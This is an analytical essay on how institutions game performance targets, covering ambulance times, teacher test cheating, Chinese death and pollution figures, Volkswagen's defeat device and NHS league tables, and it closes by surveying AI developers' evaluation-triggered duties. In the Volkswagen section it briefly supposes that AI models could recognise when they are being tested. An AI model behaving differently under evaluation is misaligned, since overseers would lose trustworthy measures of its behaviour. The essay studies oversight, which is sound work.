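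They looked for a spike like the one just before four hours in emergency departments. If services recorded response times honestly, the number of calls should fall unevenly but gradually beyond the most common response times, with no sudden drop at 8 minutes. Some services had too many calls just before 8 minutes and too few just after, and one had a large spike at 8 minutes.

Where they saw a clear break, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time between 7:01 and 8:00 and extended it over the next minute. Suppose a service recorded 60 calls between 7:01 and 7:10, 58 in the next ten seconds, and so on down to 50 in the last ten seconds before 8 minutes. The extended line would predict about 258 calls between 8:01 and 9:00. The inspectors also calculated how far the real number might differ from the prediction by chance. In most of the services with a significant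 break, the recorded number fell outside the range that should contain it 95 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that someone altered the times, but it gives only a rough idea of how many were altered. False entries of 8 minutes fall within the minute used to make the prediction, so they can change the slope of the line. The shape of the whole chart also matters, because a spike can come from poor record-keeping rather than gaming. One service had a spike at every minute because its staff often entered times by hand and rounded them.

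About a third of the services had altered times. The worst alterations added at most 6 percentage points, which was small compared with improvements of up to 20 points.

The method works only if people alter times close to the cut-off. If a service started the clock 30 seconds late on every call, all its recorded times would be shorter, but the chart would still decline smoothly through 8 minutes. The official rules said when the clock should start, but services differed in practice.

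Detection did not always end the practice. The inspectors had found Wiltshire's ambulance service among the worst offenders. In 2007 public auditors reported that its control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls and nearly 90 less urgent ones between April 2005 and July 2006. The service had changed its leadership at least twice since the original finding. These changes to call times came after the period covered by the last star ratings, which ended in March 2005, but the 8-minute target remained. The auditors blamed the combination of data that staff could easily change and managers whose jobs depended on targets.

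### Teachers who changed the answers

In 1996, Chicago's school district introduced probation for schools and minimum test scores for students to be promoted, which gave teachers a stronger motive to falsify results. They also had the opportunity, because staff were supposed to "clean" the answer sheets after the test by erasing stray marks and darkening faint answers.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt searched for signs of cheating in the answers of pupils in grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000. They used more than 40,000 class records, each covering one class in one year.

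One sign is a large rise in scores that disappears. Pupils learn nothing when a teacher corrects their answer sheets, so their scores should rise sharply that year and then rise very little, or fall, the next. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain from 0 (the smallest in the district) to 1 (the largest). If a is the rank of this year's gain and b is the rank of the same pupils' gain next year, their measure is:

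a² + (1 − b)²

A class with ranks of 0.95 and then 0.10 scores 1.71, while a class in the middle both years scores 0.5.

They also looked for suspicious answers, using four measures:

- how unlikely the class's most unusual block of identical answers was, given the pupils' past scores and backgrounds;
- how similar the pupils' answers were across the whole test;
- whether that similarity was concentrated in a few questions;
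- whether pupils got hard questions right but easy ones wrong.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Scores may rise and then stall because an excellent teacher is followed by a poor one, and answers may be similar because a teacher spent weeks on one topic. In most classes, the two signs were only weakly related. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share whose scores had jumped and then stalled rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classes would have shown both signs if the weak relationship in the rest of the district had held there too, and counted the excess as cheating.

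On this basis, teachers or administrators cheated in about 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. The estimates ranged from 3.4 to 5.6 per cent, depending on what counted as suspicious. They are probably too low. When the researchers imitated cheating by changing six consecutive answers for half a class on real answer sheets, they detected it less than 60 per cent of the time. When they changed three answers for a quarter of the class, they detected it only 4 per cent of the time. When they simulated good teaching that raised half the pupils' scores by six questions, they wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of cases.

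Cheating also rose with the stakes. After the 1996 reforms, it increased sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or strong ones. By the strictest definition, the rate of cheating on any single test was 1.1 per cent. In a class whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, probation raised the rate by 0.43 percentage points and the new promotion rule raised it by about 0.65. The district did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during these years, so the threat alone seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

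The strongest check came in 2002, when the district let the researchers help choose classrooms to test again. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, report the results for 117 classrooms. Specially trained staff gave a different version of the test three to four weeks after the official one and guarded the answer sheets closely. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the scale used here, and the reading results were:

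| Classrooms | Gain from 2001 to the official 2002 test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

Pupils knew that the retest would not count, and some may have tried less hard, but if that had been the main cause of the falls, scores should have dropped by similar amounts in all four groups. The results in mathematics were less clear. Scores fell by 10.7 points in the most suspicious classes and by 3.3 in the classes with large gains but ordinary answers.

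The false scores did a less obvious harm by hiding the classes that most needed help. The pupils in the second row of the table seemed to have made slightly more than a normal year's progress on the official test, but the retest suggests that they had made only about half a year's.

The district began investigating 29 classrooms. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, later reported that the district had fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals.

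### Deaths that stop at the limit

Deaths should be harder to falsify than test scores or response times, because each death leaves a body. In 2004 China gave each province an annual "death ceiling", a limit on accidental deaths at work and elsewhere. The responsible officials could lose a promotion if their province exceeded it. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the results in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017).

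They divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so any figure above 1 meant a missed target. The results bunched at or just below 1. In an interview with the American Economic Association, *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman gives the example of a province that makes sure to report 1,300 deaths and not 1,301. The figures for the first three quarters of the year showed no such bunching, so officials seem to have made the adjustment near the end of the year.

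Provinces finished just below the ceiling much more often than just above it, which suggests that officials adjusted the records, even if they also prevented some deaths. A province close to its ceiling in November could reduce deaths by shutting its most dangerous mines until January, but officials could not control the exact number this way. Some provinces would finish well below the ceiling, and one more accident would push others over it.

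Fisman claims only that officials found some way to adjust the numbers, not that deaths went unreported. They might, for example, have put some deaths in a different category. He compares this with Chicago, where press investigations alleged that police under pressure to reduce homicides had reclassified some of them as deaths from natural causes.

Reported deaths fell by about 45 per cent between 2005 and 2012, roughly what the ceilings required. The bunching does not show how much of this fall came from misreporting. With a ceiling of 1,300, a province with 1,310 deaths could reclassify ten and a province with 1,600 could reclassify 300, and both would report the same figure. Fisman and Wang also found that reported deaths fell more where provinces gave city officials safety incentives of their own, which could mean more safety work, more reclassification or both.

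### When machines took over the readings

Chinese cities also reported their own air quality, and the central government counted each city's "Blue Sky" days. Slides published in May 2026 by the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research (ABFER) cite an earlier study that found readings bunched at the Blue Sky cut-off. As with the death ceilings, the bunching suggested manipulation but could not show how polluted the air really was.

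Better evidence came when the government built a national network of about 1,500 automatic monitoring stations, which gave local officials less control over the readings. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the switch. Cities switched on different days, so a national event, such as a cold spell that made people burn more coal, could not explain a jump at each city's own date.

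When cities switched to automatic monitoring, reported levels of PM10, airborne particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. Pollution itself was very unlikely to jump on the day a city switched, so the earlier readings were probably too low. If the automatic readings were right, cities had been reporting a true level of 135 as 100, leaving out about 26 per cent of the pollution.

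Greenstone and colleagues also found that under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. Officials in dirtier cities had more to hide. New equipment might read higher than old equipment even if nobody had cheated, but that would not obviously produce this pattern.

False readings also misled residents. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, and such searches strongly predict purchases. Some residents would presumably have protected themselves earlier if the readings had been accurate.

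Officials still have an incentive to interfere when monitoring is automated. Newer research on Chinese pollution control, discussed in the ABFER slides, links collusive ties with monitors to under-reporting. An official who cannot edit a reading could also change what the instrument detects, for example by spraying water to settle the dust around it. The instrument would then accurately measure air that is cleaner than the air people breathe elsewhere.

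### Cleaner air one day in six

In the United States, many official monitors of particle pollution have taken readings only once every six days. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates in advance, so anyone who wants lower readings knows which days to cut pollution. Honestly reported readings from every sixth day would be a fair sample if pollution did not depend on the schedule.

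In *Unwatched Pollution*, Eric Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare air quality on the days when monitors took readings, once every six days, with the days between. Air quality in monitored areas was significantly worse on the unmonitored days. Lighter weekend traffic could not explain the difference, because a six-day cycle moves through every day of the week. Nor could the weather, which doesn't follow a six-day cycle.

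The gap was small on average but larger in periods of high pollution, when a city was at greater risk of breaking federal standards. This suggests that people reduced pollution on monitored days because the readings could have consequences. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments were partly involved. Warnings can reduce pollution by encouraging residents to drive less, for example.

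Lower pollution on monitored days can mislead the regulator even if every reading is accurate. Suppose pollution is 40 units on the one monitored day in each six-day cycle and 42 on the other five. The official average is 40, but residents breathe an average of 41.7. If the legal limit were 41, the city would comply on paper, and an audit of the monitor would find nothing wrong.

The measure still does some good, because the air really is cleaner one day in six. It is harder to know whether people would have made the same effort, or spread it more evenly, without a schedule. Some pollution may also have moved to unmonitored days, for instance if a plant postponed its dirtiest work until after a reading. Satellites measure particles through the whole depth of the atmosphere, not just at street level, so they are better for comparing days than for measuring exactly what residents breathed.

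### Volkswagen and the test its cars could recognise

Zou's cities knew the date of the test, whereas Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect a test while it was happening. American regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers and followed a fixed sequence of speeds. The procedure was public, and a car on rollers differs from one on a road in ways that software can detect, such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stays almost still. Volkswagen's software used signs like these to recognise a test and turn the emissions controls up. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and contribute to smog.

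The laboratory readings were accurate, because the cars were clean while they were on the rollers. Volkswagen still deceived the regulators by concealing the software when it applied for approval. Checking the laboratory's instruments or repeating the same test would not have exposed the deception, because the cars would have passed again.

Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash (2017) argue in *The Law of the Test* that the scandal also reveals a weakness in performance-based regulation, where the government sets a required result and lets companies decide how to achieve it. The government wants low emissions whenever people drive, but it cannot measure every car on every journey, so in practice the rule requires low emissions only under test conditions. A company can meet that requirement without achieving the wider goal, much as a school can raise its scores without teaching the whole subject.

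With a fixed, public test procedure, manufacturers know what they are designing for, two laboratories can get the same result for the same car, and a company that fails can check why. But a dishonest manufacturer also knows exactly which conditions its software has to recognise. A similar problem could arise with AI models that recognise when someone is testing them.

In 1998, years before the Volkswagen scandal, seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled charges by the American government that their engines met emissions limits in the test but used different settings during long-distance driving. Regulators therefore knew of the problem, but still relied heavily on a predictable laboratory procedure for passenger cars.

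Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy in 2013 and 2014 by putting portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and driving them on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made it less likely that the equipment was faulty or that no diesel could comply in normal driving.

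The road tests did not show why the two results differed. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California regulators retested them and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its next models. It later said about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used in the deception.

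### How the deception came to light

The false ambulance times and death figures were detectable because they clustered around a known cut-off. Checking for such clusters is easy because the overseer already has the records, but a more careful falsifier could avoid creating them. Ambulance staff who entered a range of times between 6 and 8 minutes would have left a much less obvious spike. In Chicago, the researchers found it harder to detect cheats who changed scattered answers instead of a single block.

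Statistical checks on the official results would have been much less useful in the Volkswagen case, because those results were genuine measurements. Detecting the cheating took a second source of data that covered ordinary driving, just as Zou needed satellite data for the days between official readings. It also mattered that the second source was independent. Volkswagen did not control the equipment used on the road, and Chicago's teachers did not handle the retest.

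Whistle-blowers can reveal methods of misreporting that leave no pattern in the data. In 2006, whistle-blowers at one ambulance service contacted the NHS counter-fraud service. Bevan and Hamblin report that an audit then found inaccurate response times at six of 31 services. Some had not started the clock as soon as a call came in, and others had not synchronised the control room's clocks with those of the paramedics. In some cases, staff had changed the urgency of a call afterwards to fit the time the ambulance took.

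The Chicago retest also included four classrooms about which the district had received anonymous tips. The statistics alone were not suspicious enough for the researchers to select any of the four. Reading scores in these classrooms fell by an average of 6.8 points, about three times the fall in the randomly chosen classrooms. Their gains were still above average, so part of the pupils' progress was probably real.

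## Whether such regimes do more good than harm

People game most targets that matter to them, but gaming alone doesn't show that a government should drop a target. English ambulance services altered some recorded response times, yet most of their improvement was real. To judge a regime, researchers have to weigh real gains in the measured work against losses elsewhere, and compare the result with what would have happened without the regime.

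Two papers on England's star ratings reach different verdicts on this, although Gwyn Bevan co-wrote both.

### The argument for sanctions

The more favourable paper is by Bevan and Hamblin. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reports that protect everyone's reputation rarely change what people do.
2. Publicly naming the worst performers does change what they do.
3. People will game any measure that they take seriously.
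4. Gaming is therefore a reason to police a regime, not to drop it.

To support the first premise, they point to Scotland, which began publishing hospital results such as deaths after heart attacks in 1984. The reports were meant not to damage reputations, and the last one stressed that it was not a league table. Evaluations found that hospital staff rarely used them. But the reports were also hard to read and relied on poor data, so their gentle tone may not have been the main reason for this.

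New York's reports on heart surgery support the second premise. According to one account that Bevan and Hamblin cite, almost all the hospitals that used the data to improve were ones that the state had named for high death rates. Patients did not avoid those hospitals, and insurers did not penalise them. The same account says that mediocre hospitals, which nobody had shamed, largely ignored the data. Publishing results may therefore change only those publicly identified as failing.

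All four countries of the United Kingdom adopted the target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening ambulance calls within eight minutes, but only England built it into a public ranking. English services met the target on average from 2003, while those in Scotland and Wales stayed below 60 per cent. Northern Ireland reached 51 per cent in 2005–06. The Welsh service spent more per head than rural services in England but still missed the target. The government lowered it to 65 per cent and then to 60, and the service missed those targets too.

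The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because some English services altered their times or applied a convenient definition of a life-threatening call, and Scotland did not plan to meet the target until 2007–08. But the known alterations were too small to explain a difference of more than 15 percentage points.

The conclusion also depends on someone policing the regime well enough to keep the harm below the benefit. England did this poorly. A parliamentary committee heard about the problems with ambulance data in 2002, but the government did not fix them while the star ratings lasted. Bevan and Hamblin themselves criticise this failure, and think it undermined public belief in the real improvements.

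Bevan was not a neutral observer. He had led the health inspectorate's work on developing the star ratings, according to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*.

### The argument that nobody can know

Bevan and Hood accept that reported performance improved dramatically, but doubt that anyone can know the net effect. The rated organisations supplied much of their own data, and because there were no systematic audits, evidence of gaming emerged largely by chance.

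When auditors spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. An earlier inquiry found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. At five of the nine, the adjustments came to light only after pressure from outsiders.

Bevan and Hood call this lack of checking the "audit hole". They suggest that it may have suited the government, since ministers who do not look for gaming can keep announcing success. Soviet supervisors similarly had a stake in the same figures as the factories they oversaw, so they deliberately overlooked the gaming.

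An audit of waiting lists would still miss harm to patients who were not on them, such as the eye patients whose follow-up appointments one hospital delayed, so the figures cannot show whether the gains outweighed the losses. The losses were not necessarily larger, and Bevan and Hood do not propose scrapping targets. They think the alternatives also have serious problems, and they want better auditing, much as Bevan and Hamblin do. The main disagreement is about what to believe until that auditing happens.

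Researchers can make progress on this question by examining records the regime did not use to judge hospitals, such as deaths or emergency admissions. If the targets drew effort away from other patients, some of the damage should appear in those records.

### Waiting lists in England and its neighbours

The UK offers a natural experiment on waiting times because England adopted its regime just after Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland gained control of their own health services. At the end of March 2003, virtually no one in England was recorded as waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission. The recorded share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

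Extra money cannot easily explain this. English health spending rose quickly, but according to the LSE account, spending in the other three countries rose too. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compares England with Wales, which had similar policies, organisation and resources before 2001. After that, the main difference between the two countries was what happened to hospitals that failed.

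The most thorough search for harm is by Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*. They used records of individual admissions in England and Scotland from 1997 to 2004. These show how long each treated patient had waited, so the researchers did not have to rely on the published waiting lists. They then estimated how waits changed after the targets came in, allowing for a trend common to both countries:

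| Patients, ordered by length of wait | Change in England (days) | Change in Scotland (days) | Difference (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile (short wait) | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| 25th percentile | +0.5 | −0.6 | +1.1 |
| Median | −1.2 | −2.2 | +1.0 |
| 75th percentile | −11.0 | +0.4 | −11.4 |
| 90th percentile (long wait) | −7.3 | +48.2 | −55.4 |
| Mean | −0.7 | +12.0 | −12.7 |

Propper and colleagues treat the last column as the effect of the targets. If that is right, the targets cut the average patient's wait by about 13 days, cut long waits the most, and lengthened short waits by about a day.

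Most of the 55-day difference at the 90th percentile arose because waits in Scotland got longer. As an estimate of the targets' effect, it is right only if English waits would have lengthened in the same way without targets. Trends in Wales and Northern Ireland were similar to Scotland's, which supports this assumption. But if something specific to the other countries lengthened their waits, the estimate is too high. At the 75th percentile, nearly all the difference came from shorter waits in England.

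An earlier study, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), compared England with Scotland. It found that the targets reduced the share of people with long waits in both published and unpublished data, though results varied between the two. A seminar summary from the Office of Health Economics (2016) puts the fall in the share waiting over six months at about 6 or 7 percentage points.

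Hospitals might have achieved this at the expense of other patients, so Propper and colleagues looked for losses in several places:

- **Fewer planned operations.** Planned admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland, and hospitals also added 8 per cent more patients to their lists.
- **Less emergency care, or patients sent home early.** The targets had no detectable effect on emergency admissions or length of stay.
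- **Urgent cases pushed back.** The researchers found no evidence that hospitals had reordered their lists to treat long-waiting patients ahead of more urgent ones.
- **Patients taken off the list.** Hospitals did remove or suspend some patients, which stopped their waits from counting.
- **Worse results.** Death rates showed no decline in the quality of care, and some outcomes improved.

This is strong evidence against the fear that hospitals met the targets by neglecting everyone else. It weakens Bevan and Hood's argument but does not refute it, because death rates can't show whether patients lost their sight, were in pain for longer or went home without an explanation of their treatment. The 25 eye patients would not have affected any of these measures.

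### The four-hour target and deaths

The four-hour limit in emergency departments was a more likely source of harm, since staff had to make medical decisions under time pressure. It reduced recorded waits quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004, according to official figures that Bevan and Hood cite.

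Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined all 155 English hospital trusts. They found dramatic improvements between 2003 and 2006, and no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted. But in surveys, doctors reported that many hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period in which the government measured performance. Both may be true, because a week of cancelled operations could easily go unnoticed in three years of data.

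The deadline also seems to have affected who got a hospital bed. According to the King's Fund, a health charity, 66 per cent of patients who left in the last ten minutes before the deadline were admitted to a ward, compared with 21 per cent of all emergency patients. Sicker patients take longer to assess, which explains some of the difference. But Gruber, Hoe and Stoye found extra admissions under the target, which suggests that the deadline also contributed.

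Deaths among affected patients had fallen by 14 per cent. To find out why, the three researchers compared patients with more and less serious conditions, and hospitals with more and less crowding. The results suggested that quicker treatment, rather than the extra admissions, had saved lives. They judged the lives saved to be worth the cost, even though the target had distorted some medical decisions.

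The four-hour limit on emergency department stays is the best evidence that a crude target can do good. It had no clinical basis for any particular patient, and staff moved many patients out just before they reached it, yet fewer people died. But the estimate of deaths covers only patients in the department, so it would miss someone who died at home while the ambulance they needed was waiting outside a hospital.

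### Mid Staffordshire

In the same years, one of the worst scandals in the history of the NHS took place at a hospital in Stafford, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust. A public inquiry led by the lawyer Robert Francis examined the period from 2005 to 2009 and reported in 2013. Some patients had gone without water or help with eating, and others had lain in soiled bedding. Staff said they feared losing their jobs if emergency patients waited more than four hours.

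The inquiry blamed the failure partly on the trust putting waiting-time targets, balanced budgets and foundation trust status (which brings more independence from the government) ahead of acceptable care. The trust had also cut staff to save money, and a trust under the same financial pressure might have failed even without the targets.

The Stafford scandal is consistent with the fall in deaths across England, because an average over more than 150 trusts can improve while one trust becomes dangerous. The scandal shows that a regime can turn managers' attention away from suffering that staff and families can plainly see. Gubb (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, had argued that the service's hardest problems, such as poor communication and teamwork, were cultural and that targets had made them worse. Stafford fits that description, but one hospital is not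 enough to establish that targets had this effect in general.

How much weight to give Stafford depends partly on values. Someone who compares total lives saved and lost will probably favour the four-hour target, while someone who thinks a public hospital must never neglect patients as badly as Stafford did may prefer a regime with smaller average gains but a lower risk of such neglect.

### What sanctions did for pupils

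Studies of schools can avoid inflated scores by using tests that schools have no reason to coach for. Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, used the federal test that carries no consequences. They compared states where the 2002 law first held schools to account for their scores with states that were already doing this, where the law changed less.

By 2007, the law had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, close to the effect of small classes on reading in the Tennessee study. Eighth-grade mathematics also improved, particularly among low-achieving groups. There was no evidence of a gain in fourth-grade reading. Schools had given more time to both subjects, so pupils seem to have lost lessons in art or history to extra reading lessons that brought no measurable benefit.

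Test scores matter mainly for what they lead to. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed Texas high-school pupils of the 1990s into adulthood. The state rated each school largely by its pass rates and raised the standards over the decade, so the pressure on a school changed from one year group to the next. This let the researchers compare pupils at the same school who had faced different levels of pressure.

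When a school risked the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", its pupils did better on the state test. They were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25. Test coaching is unlikely to produce all of these effects, so the pupils had probably learned something useful.

Where a school was instead trying to reach the higher "Recognized" rating, pupils did not benefit overall, and low-scoring pupils did much worse. They were less likely to complete a degree and earned less at 25. These schools had put more of their low-scoring pupils into special education, which exempted them from the tests that counted. A school with a fairly good pass rate can improve it by removing a few pupils who would fail, but a school with many failing pupils gains less from this and may have to teach better. The same test and rating system, in the same state, helped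 some weak pupils and harmed others.

Wales did the reverse when it stopped publishing school league tables in 2001, while England continued. In *A natural experiment in school accountability*, Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2013) compared pupils' progress in the two countries before and after the change. Welsh schools became markedly less effective, except those in the top quarter of the old tables, which were as effective as before. As with New York's hospitals, the pressure seems to have mattered mostly for those near the bottom.

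The comparison relies on exams at 16, which were the indicator in England's league tables. English schools had more reason than Welsh schools to coach for them, so some of the gap may be score inflation in England.

### Labels that made little difference

Other schools hardly responded to a bad result. After 2011, Michigan labelled its lowest-performing schools "Priority" and those with the widest gaps between strong and weak pupils "Focus". *Differentiated Accountability and Education Production* (Hemelt and Jacob, 2017) compared schools that barely qualified for a label with schools that barely avoided one. Neither label had much effect on staffing, the mix of pupils or achievement. The mathematics gap in Focus schools narrowed slightly at first, but only because the stronger pupils did worse.

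Pakistan's Punjab province ran a far larger scheme. From December 2011 to May 2018, inspectors made an unannounced visit to each of its about 52,000 schools on a random day every month. Senior officials received a monthly report that rated each local area of about 20 schools green, orange or red on measures such as teachers' and pupils' attendance. The chief minister regularly chaired meetings where officials responsible for red areas were reprimanded in front of their colleagues.

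Teachers' attendance rose after an area turned red, but *Command and Can't Control* (Gulzar, Ladino and colleagues, 2023) shows that this was not proof that the scheme worked. The people running it may well have thought it was. Suppose an area turns red when fewer than 85 per cent of its teachers are present. Attendance is usually 90 per cent, but illness reduces it to 84 in one month. The area turns red and the official is reprimanded, but attendance returns to 90 only because the teachers recover. In a neighbouring area, attendance falls from 90 to 86, which is not low enough to turn the area red, and it also returns to 90.

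Gulzar and colleagues made this comparison with nearly two million monthly school records. Schools in areas just below the line recovered no faster than similar schools in areas just above it. Flagging also did not consistently increase visits from local officials, and there was no sign that it led to head teachers being transferred. The inspectors' data agreed closely with a separate school census, so false records do not explain the result.

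The officials may have had little power to respond. Civil-service rules protected staff, and the government did not tie salaries to results. A red flag was also a weak signal, since 82 per cent of areas received at least one, often because of a single bad month. Yet a smaller trial in Punjab that the researchers mention found that flagging poorly performing clinics improved health workers' attendance. Tanzania's lowest-ranked schools also improved without formal sanctions, though partly by losing pupils.

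The studies of Punjab and Michigan compare labelled schools with schools that only just escaped the label. They therefore measure the effect of the label itself, which is narrower than what the studies of Wales and No Child Left Behind measure. If fear of being labelled made every school work harder, both groups would improve and the comparison would not detect it. The same districts in Punjab tended to stay at the bottom, but this doesn't settle whether the regime helped, because every district could improve without the ranking changing. The Punjab and Michigan studies are good evidence against relying on the label itself to turn a school around, and weaker evidence against the whole regime.

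### The return of hospital league tables

England brought back hospital rankings in September 2025. NHS England, which runs the health service, published tables of 205 trusts and said it would update them every quarter. It sorted the trusts into four groups using measures that included waiting times, quality of care and finances. The best trusts were to get more freedom over their spending, while the worst were to get closer support and their senior managers could lose pay.

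The new tables are public, regular and easy to read, which are the features Bevan and Hamblin think a regime needs. They also limit how high a trust with a budget deficit can rank. This puts trusts under pressure over waiting times and finances at the same time, as Mid Staffordshire was. However, the new tables include more information on the quality of care than the star ratings did.

About a year of results is too little to judge the new tables by. Propper's team had two years of data from before the star ratings and four from after, and could compare England with a neighbouring country that did not use the ratings. The new tables covered every English trust from the start, so researchers will again have to look outside England for a comparison. A trust that rises from the bottom group may also simply be recovering from a bad quarter, like the flagged schools in Punjab.

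### When the good outweighs the harm

The clearest successes came where the indicator was itself something people wanted. A shorter wait benefits the patient, whatever else the hospital does. LSE's account of Bevan's work similarly concludes that sanctions can work when a target captures an important part of performance and is hard to manipulate. It gives policing as an example of the opposite, where pressure to meet proxy targets can make performance worse. Waiting times could be manipulated too, but treating patients sooner was easier than hiding all of them.

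Targets also worked better where performance had been poor and had room to improve. Hospital waits in England had been a national grievance for decades, and Propper and colleagues suggest that targets may work best where people widely agree that something has to change. Texas schools at risk of the lowest rating, and Welsh schools outside the top quarter, responded more than schools already doing well.

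The people under pressure need the means to improve. English hospitals had rapidly growing budgets, and ambulance services could buy vehicles. In Punjab, by contrast, each local official was responsible for about 20 schools but had little control over staff or money. If England had introduced its targets during a period of cuts, hospitals might have had to take much more of their resources from patients whose care the targets didn't cover.

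Finally, a regime does more harm when the easiest way to improve a result is to exclude difficult cases. Surgeons in New York could decline to operate on very sick patients, and Texas schools could exempt weak pupils from the test. English emergency departments had to deal with everyone who came in, although some hospitals kept patients waiting outside in ambulances.

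## Which duties of AI developers depend on evaluation results

Most of an AI developer's legal duties depend on the size of the model or the company, not on how the model performs in tests. Test results matter mainly in the safety policies that companies write for themselves, although lawmakers have begun to hold companies to those policies. A developer faces several laws and its own policy at once, whereas a hospital under England's star ratings knew which few figures would largely decide its rating.

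Four things can set off a duty:

- size, usually the computing power ("compute") that went into training the model, or the company's revenue;
- a capability result, which suggests that the model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon;
- a safety result, which suggests how well the model behaves or how well its safeguards resist misuse;
- an incident, such as the theft of a model.

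These were the main rules in December 2026:

| Rules | Main trigger | Who tests and who judges | What follows | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Compute | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; then the European Commission's AI Office | Testing, safeguards and a report to the AI Office | The Commission: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
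| SB 53 (California) | Compute and revenue | The developer | A published safety framework that the developer must follow | The attorney general: up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Compute and revenue | The developer | Much the same as in California | The attorney general: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability results | OpenAI's staff; then its leaders | Safeguards before release, or during development | Nobody directly |
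| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability results | Anthropic's staff; then its chief executive and one other officer | Security work, risk reports and sometimes outside review | Nobody directly |

### Duties that come with size

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold, based partly on its test results. For most models, though, compute alone creates the duty to test, so a developer cannot avoid that duty by not testing, nor can it plausibly claim not to know how much compute it paid for.

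However, compute is only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, companies can build more capable models with the same compute, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. A company could also stop a training run just short of it, as some banks and French firms stay just below the thresholds that apply to them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what level of capability they would consider dangerous and what they would do if a model reached it. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk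 of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban.

In California, a company's size determines whether it needs a framework, and the framework determines what the company must do after a capability result. The company chooses the thresholds and can change them if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. California's fines are also small for companies of this size, whereas a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million under the EU AI Act.

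The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that signs must define levels of risk, test its models against them and hold a model back if the risk is unacceptable. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Of these laws, the Act comes closest to backing an evaluation-triggered obligation with a large penalty. The developer still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, though the AI Office can challenge them.

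### Duties that come with dangerous abilities

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. For each category, it sets two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", that require extra safeguards. A model reaches "High" in the first category if it could help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing the model. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards in place during development.

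A group of OpenAI employees reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who make the decision. A board committee oversees the leaders. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

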